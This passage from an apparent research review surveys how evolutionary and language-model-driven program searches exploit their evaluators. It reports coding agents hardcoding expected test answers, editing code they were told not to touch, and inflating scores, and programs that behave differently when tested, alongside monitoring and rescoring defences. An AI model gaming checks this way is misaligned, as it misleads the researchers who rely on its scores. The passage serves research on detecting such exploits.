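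Other failures do not require a clever program. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. The evaluator did not check that the number of entries kept matched the permitted number, and evolution found a program that exploited this by doing nothing. The researchers added the check and rescored the corrected programs. In a later run, the language model writing the programs altered code it was supposed to leave alone, possibly because the standard prompt had never mentioned the markers showing which code it could change.

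*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when models could rewrite a whole file than when they could make only limited edits.

Unclear instructions may matter even more. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents on programming problems. The agents wrote expected test answers directly into their code 0% to 2.1% of the time on clearly stated problems, and 22% to 44% of the time on ambiguous ones. The higher rates are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that there were very few ambiguous problems, so the exact figures are imprecise. The increase is consistent with Google DeepMind's emphasis on how people specify a task.

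Language models change how exploits arise more than how they spread. They can find an exploit in far fewer attempts than random mutation, and they can write one that switches itself off outside the test. But a researcher can tell a language model what is not allowed, which is impossible with random mutation.

### How common are these exploits?

The classic stories cannot show how common these exploits are. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs because they were surprising, so their collection overrepresents striking exploits. Ordinary publications have the opposite bias because, as Peter Bentley complained, they leave such faults out. Lehman and colleagues explain that the faults usually have little to do with the research question, and that papers tend to describe only the final, successful experiment. They suggested a survey of how often researchers are surprised, but did not carry one out.

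Retelling also obscures where these stories come from. A copy of *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely used list compiled by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, repeats the overflow version of the brake story, crediting Lehman and colleagues, instead of the earlier NaN version from Feldt. It also names the 1998 paper as the original source, although that paper never mentions the fault. At least 12 of the list's entries come from Lehman and colleagues' collection, so finding one of these stories in both places doesn't provide independent confirmation.

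The most relevant measurement so far of such exploits in programs written by language models comes from *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels written by agents. Its automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels (6.4% of all submissions), was to calculate in a lower-precision number format than the task required and convert the result back. Most of the other exploits interfered with the timing or reused stored answers.

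This is a measured rate for one numerical exploit, but it depends on the benchmark's rules. The Stanford researchers who published the 16-bit convolution would not have counted lower precision as an exploit.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, measured exploits in an evolutionary search. Their system, Vesper, gave the problem of packing 26 circles to coding agents that could read the whole project, including the scoring code. A separate language model then inspected each new program and removed any that exploited the evaluator. These are averages over two runs:

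| Model that wrote the programs | Could consult records of past attempts | Programs per run | Share flagged as exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 568 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 87 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 101 | 0% |

Runs without the inspection support the difference between the models. The larger model's programs reached scores above 10¹⁰, while the smaller model's never went above 2.636. Scores above 10¹⁰ are impossible because no circle in the square can have a radius above 0.5, so the radii of 26 circles cannot add up to more than 13, even if the circles overlap.

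Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more, but they base this on two models and one problem, which is weak evidence for a general rule. *EvilGenie* found the opposite trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, which reward-hacked less as they became more capable, though its data could not rule out that the behaviour had only moved to harder problems. The figures for Vesper also cover every kind of exploit, not only numerical ones.

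The Vesper runs are also a partial test of the takeover calculation. Each of the system's five separate populations held at most five programs, and the top program was the parent 70% of the time. An exploit in first place would therefore have been the parent of most new programs in its population. Yet without the inspection, the larger model still found a packing that scored 2.63599, equal to its best result with it. Apparently a search can keep making progress while its population contains exploits, at least if it sometimes chooses weaker parents.

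Cheating rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers divide by different totals. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts cheating only among programs that pass the visible tests. Otherwise, a model too weak to pass any test would have a cheating rate of zero. No one appears to have published a comparable rate for evolutionary search without language models.

### Rescoring the best candidates

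A general defence is to score the best candidates again with a second evaluator that calculates with more digits and shares as little code as possible with the first. Feldt's retest on 10,000 landings used the same simulator, so it met neither condition.

More digits and separate code catch different exploits:

| Exploit | Same code with 128-bit numbers | Separate evaluator with strict checks |
|---|---|---|
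| Brake program that gets NaN by overflowing | caught | caught |
| Brake program that gets NaN from zero divided by zero | missed | caught |
| Polygon with clustered points | missed | caught |
| Softmax kernel that returns zeros | missed | caught |
| Formula with a spike between training points | missed | caught only if it checks between the points |
| Robot that dives instead of walking | missed | missed |

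The invented brake formula exp(i × i) − exp(i × i) illustrates the first row. At the 270 m mark, each term is about 4 × 10³¹⁶, which is too large for a 64-bit number but well within the 128-bit limit of about 10⁴⁹³². In that format the difference is zero, so the aircraft keeps rolling and the program fails. But zero divided by zero is NaN in any floating-point format, so a second evaluator catches that exploit only if it treats NaN differently, for instance by rejecting it.

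The diving robot passes both checks because it actually travels the distance that the fitness function rewards, so someone has to watch it to notice the problem. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly. This would also have helped with the brake programs, since an aircraft that stops instantly from 80 m/s is easy to notice.

Rescoring is also useful when no one suspects an exploit. Vesper's score of 2.63599 is at least 0.000001 higher than the best packing that Agarwal checked with exact fractions, which has a sum of 2.635983. Vesper's packing may be slightly better, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would be more than enough to explain the difference. Discarding scores above 3, as Ishibashi and colleagues did in the runs without inspection, cannot detect a gain this small. An exact check of the 26 circles would show in a fraction of a second whether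 the packing is valid.

A second evaluator can check GPU kernels for faults that are wrong under any tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied such checks to kernels that had passed a standard test and found these faults in 39.5% of them. Some returned an ordinary number where the reference returned NaN, some gave a different answer on each run, and others crashed. Adding failures that depend on the tolerance raised the figure to 62.1%.

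These results show that the original scores were unreliable, but not that the kernels were exploits. *Countdown-Code* makes the same point about programs that pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, because an ordinary mistake can produce the same result. Someone has to read the program to tell an exploit from a mistake.

A second evaluator can also reject good candidates. In *Measuring the Checker* (2026), a correct kernel that adds up 4,096 terms failed the official test when the inputs had mixed signs and were 300 times larger than usual. It failed because the terms largely cancelled, as in the sums of 131,072 products. Much larger inputs that all had the same sign did not cause a failure. *MKEvolve* (2026) found a similar problem for the attention operation used in language models, calculated in a 16-bit format. A tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, while 0.01 missed two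 of five planted bugs. Checking each step separately made it easier to choose suitable tolerances.

Researchers can measure how good an evaluator is before they rely on it. *Measuring the Checker* uses 124 rules for altering code to plant faults in working kernels, then counts how many of those faults the evaluator detects. The result depends on the choice of faults, and a search may find one that nobody thought to plant.

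The second check helps most during the search. If an exploit always gets the top score, rescoring the top ten candidates in every generation would catch it while only one candidate in 1,000 has it. If the second evaluator is 100 times slower than the first, rescoring ten candidates out of 1,000 doubles the total evaluation time.

A suspicious score may also be genuine. Babak Hodjat, testing an evolutionary system on a logic problem, got solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team expected a bug in the scoring and ran the solutions on every possible input, but every answer was right. The solutions needed fewer rules because they relied on the order in which the system applied them.

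If a second check helps decide which candidates reproduce, they will evolve to exploit its faults too. Charles Ofria discovered this in an experiment with self-copying programs. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that were faster than their parents. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs evolved to recognise them and stop copying during the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent. Researchers who use a second evaluator during the search therefore need another for the final results, and the scores from that final evaluator should not affect selection.
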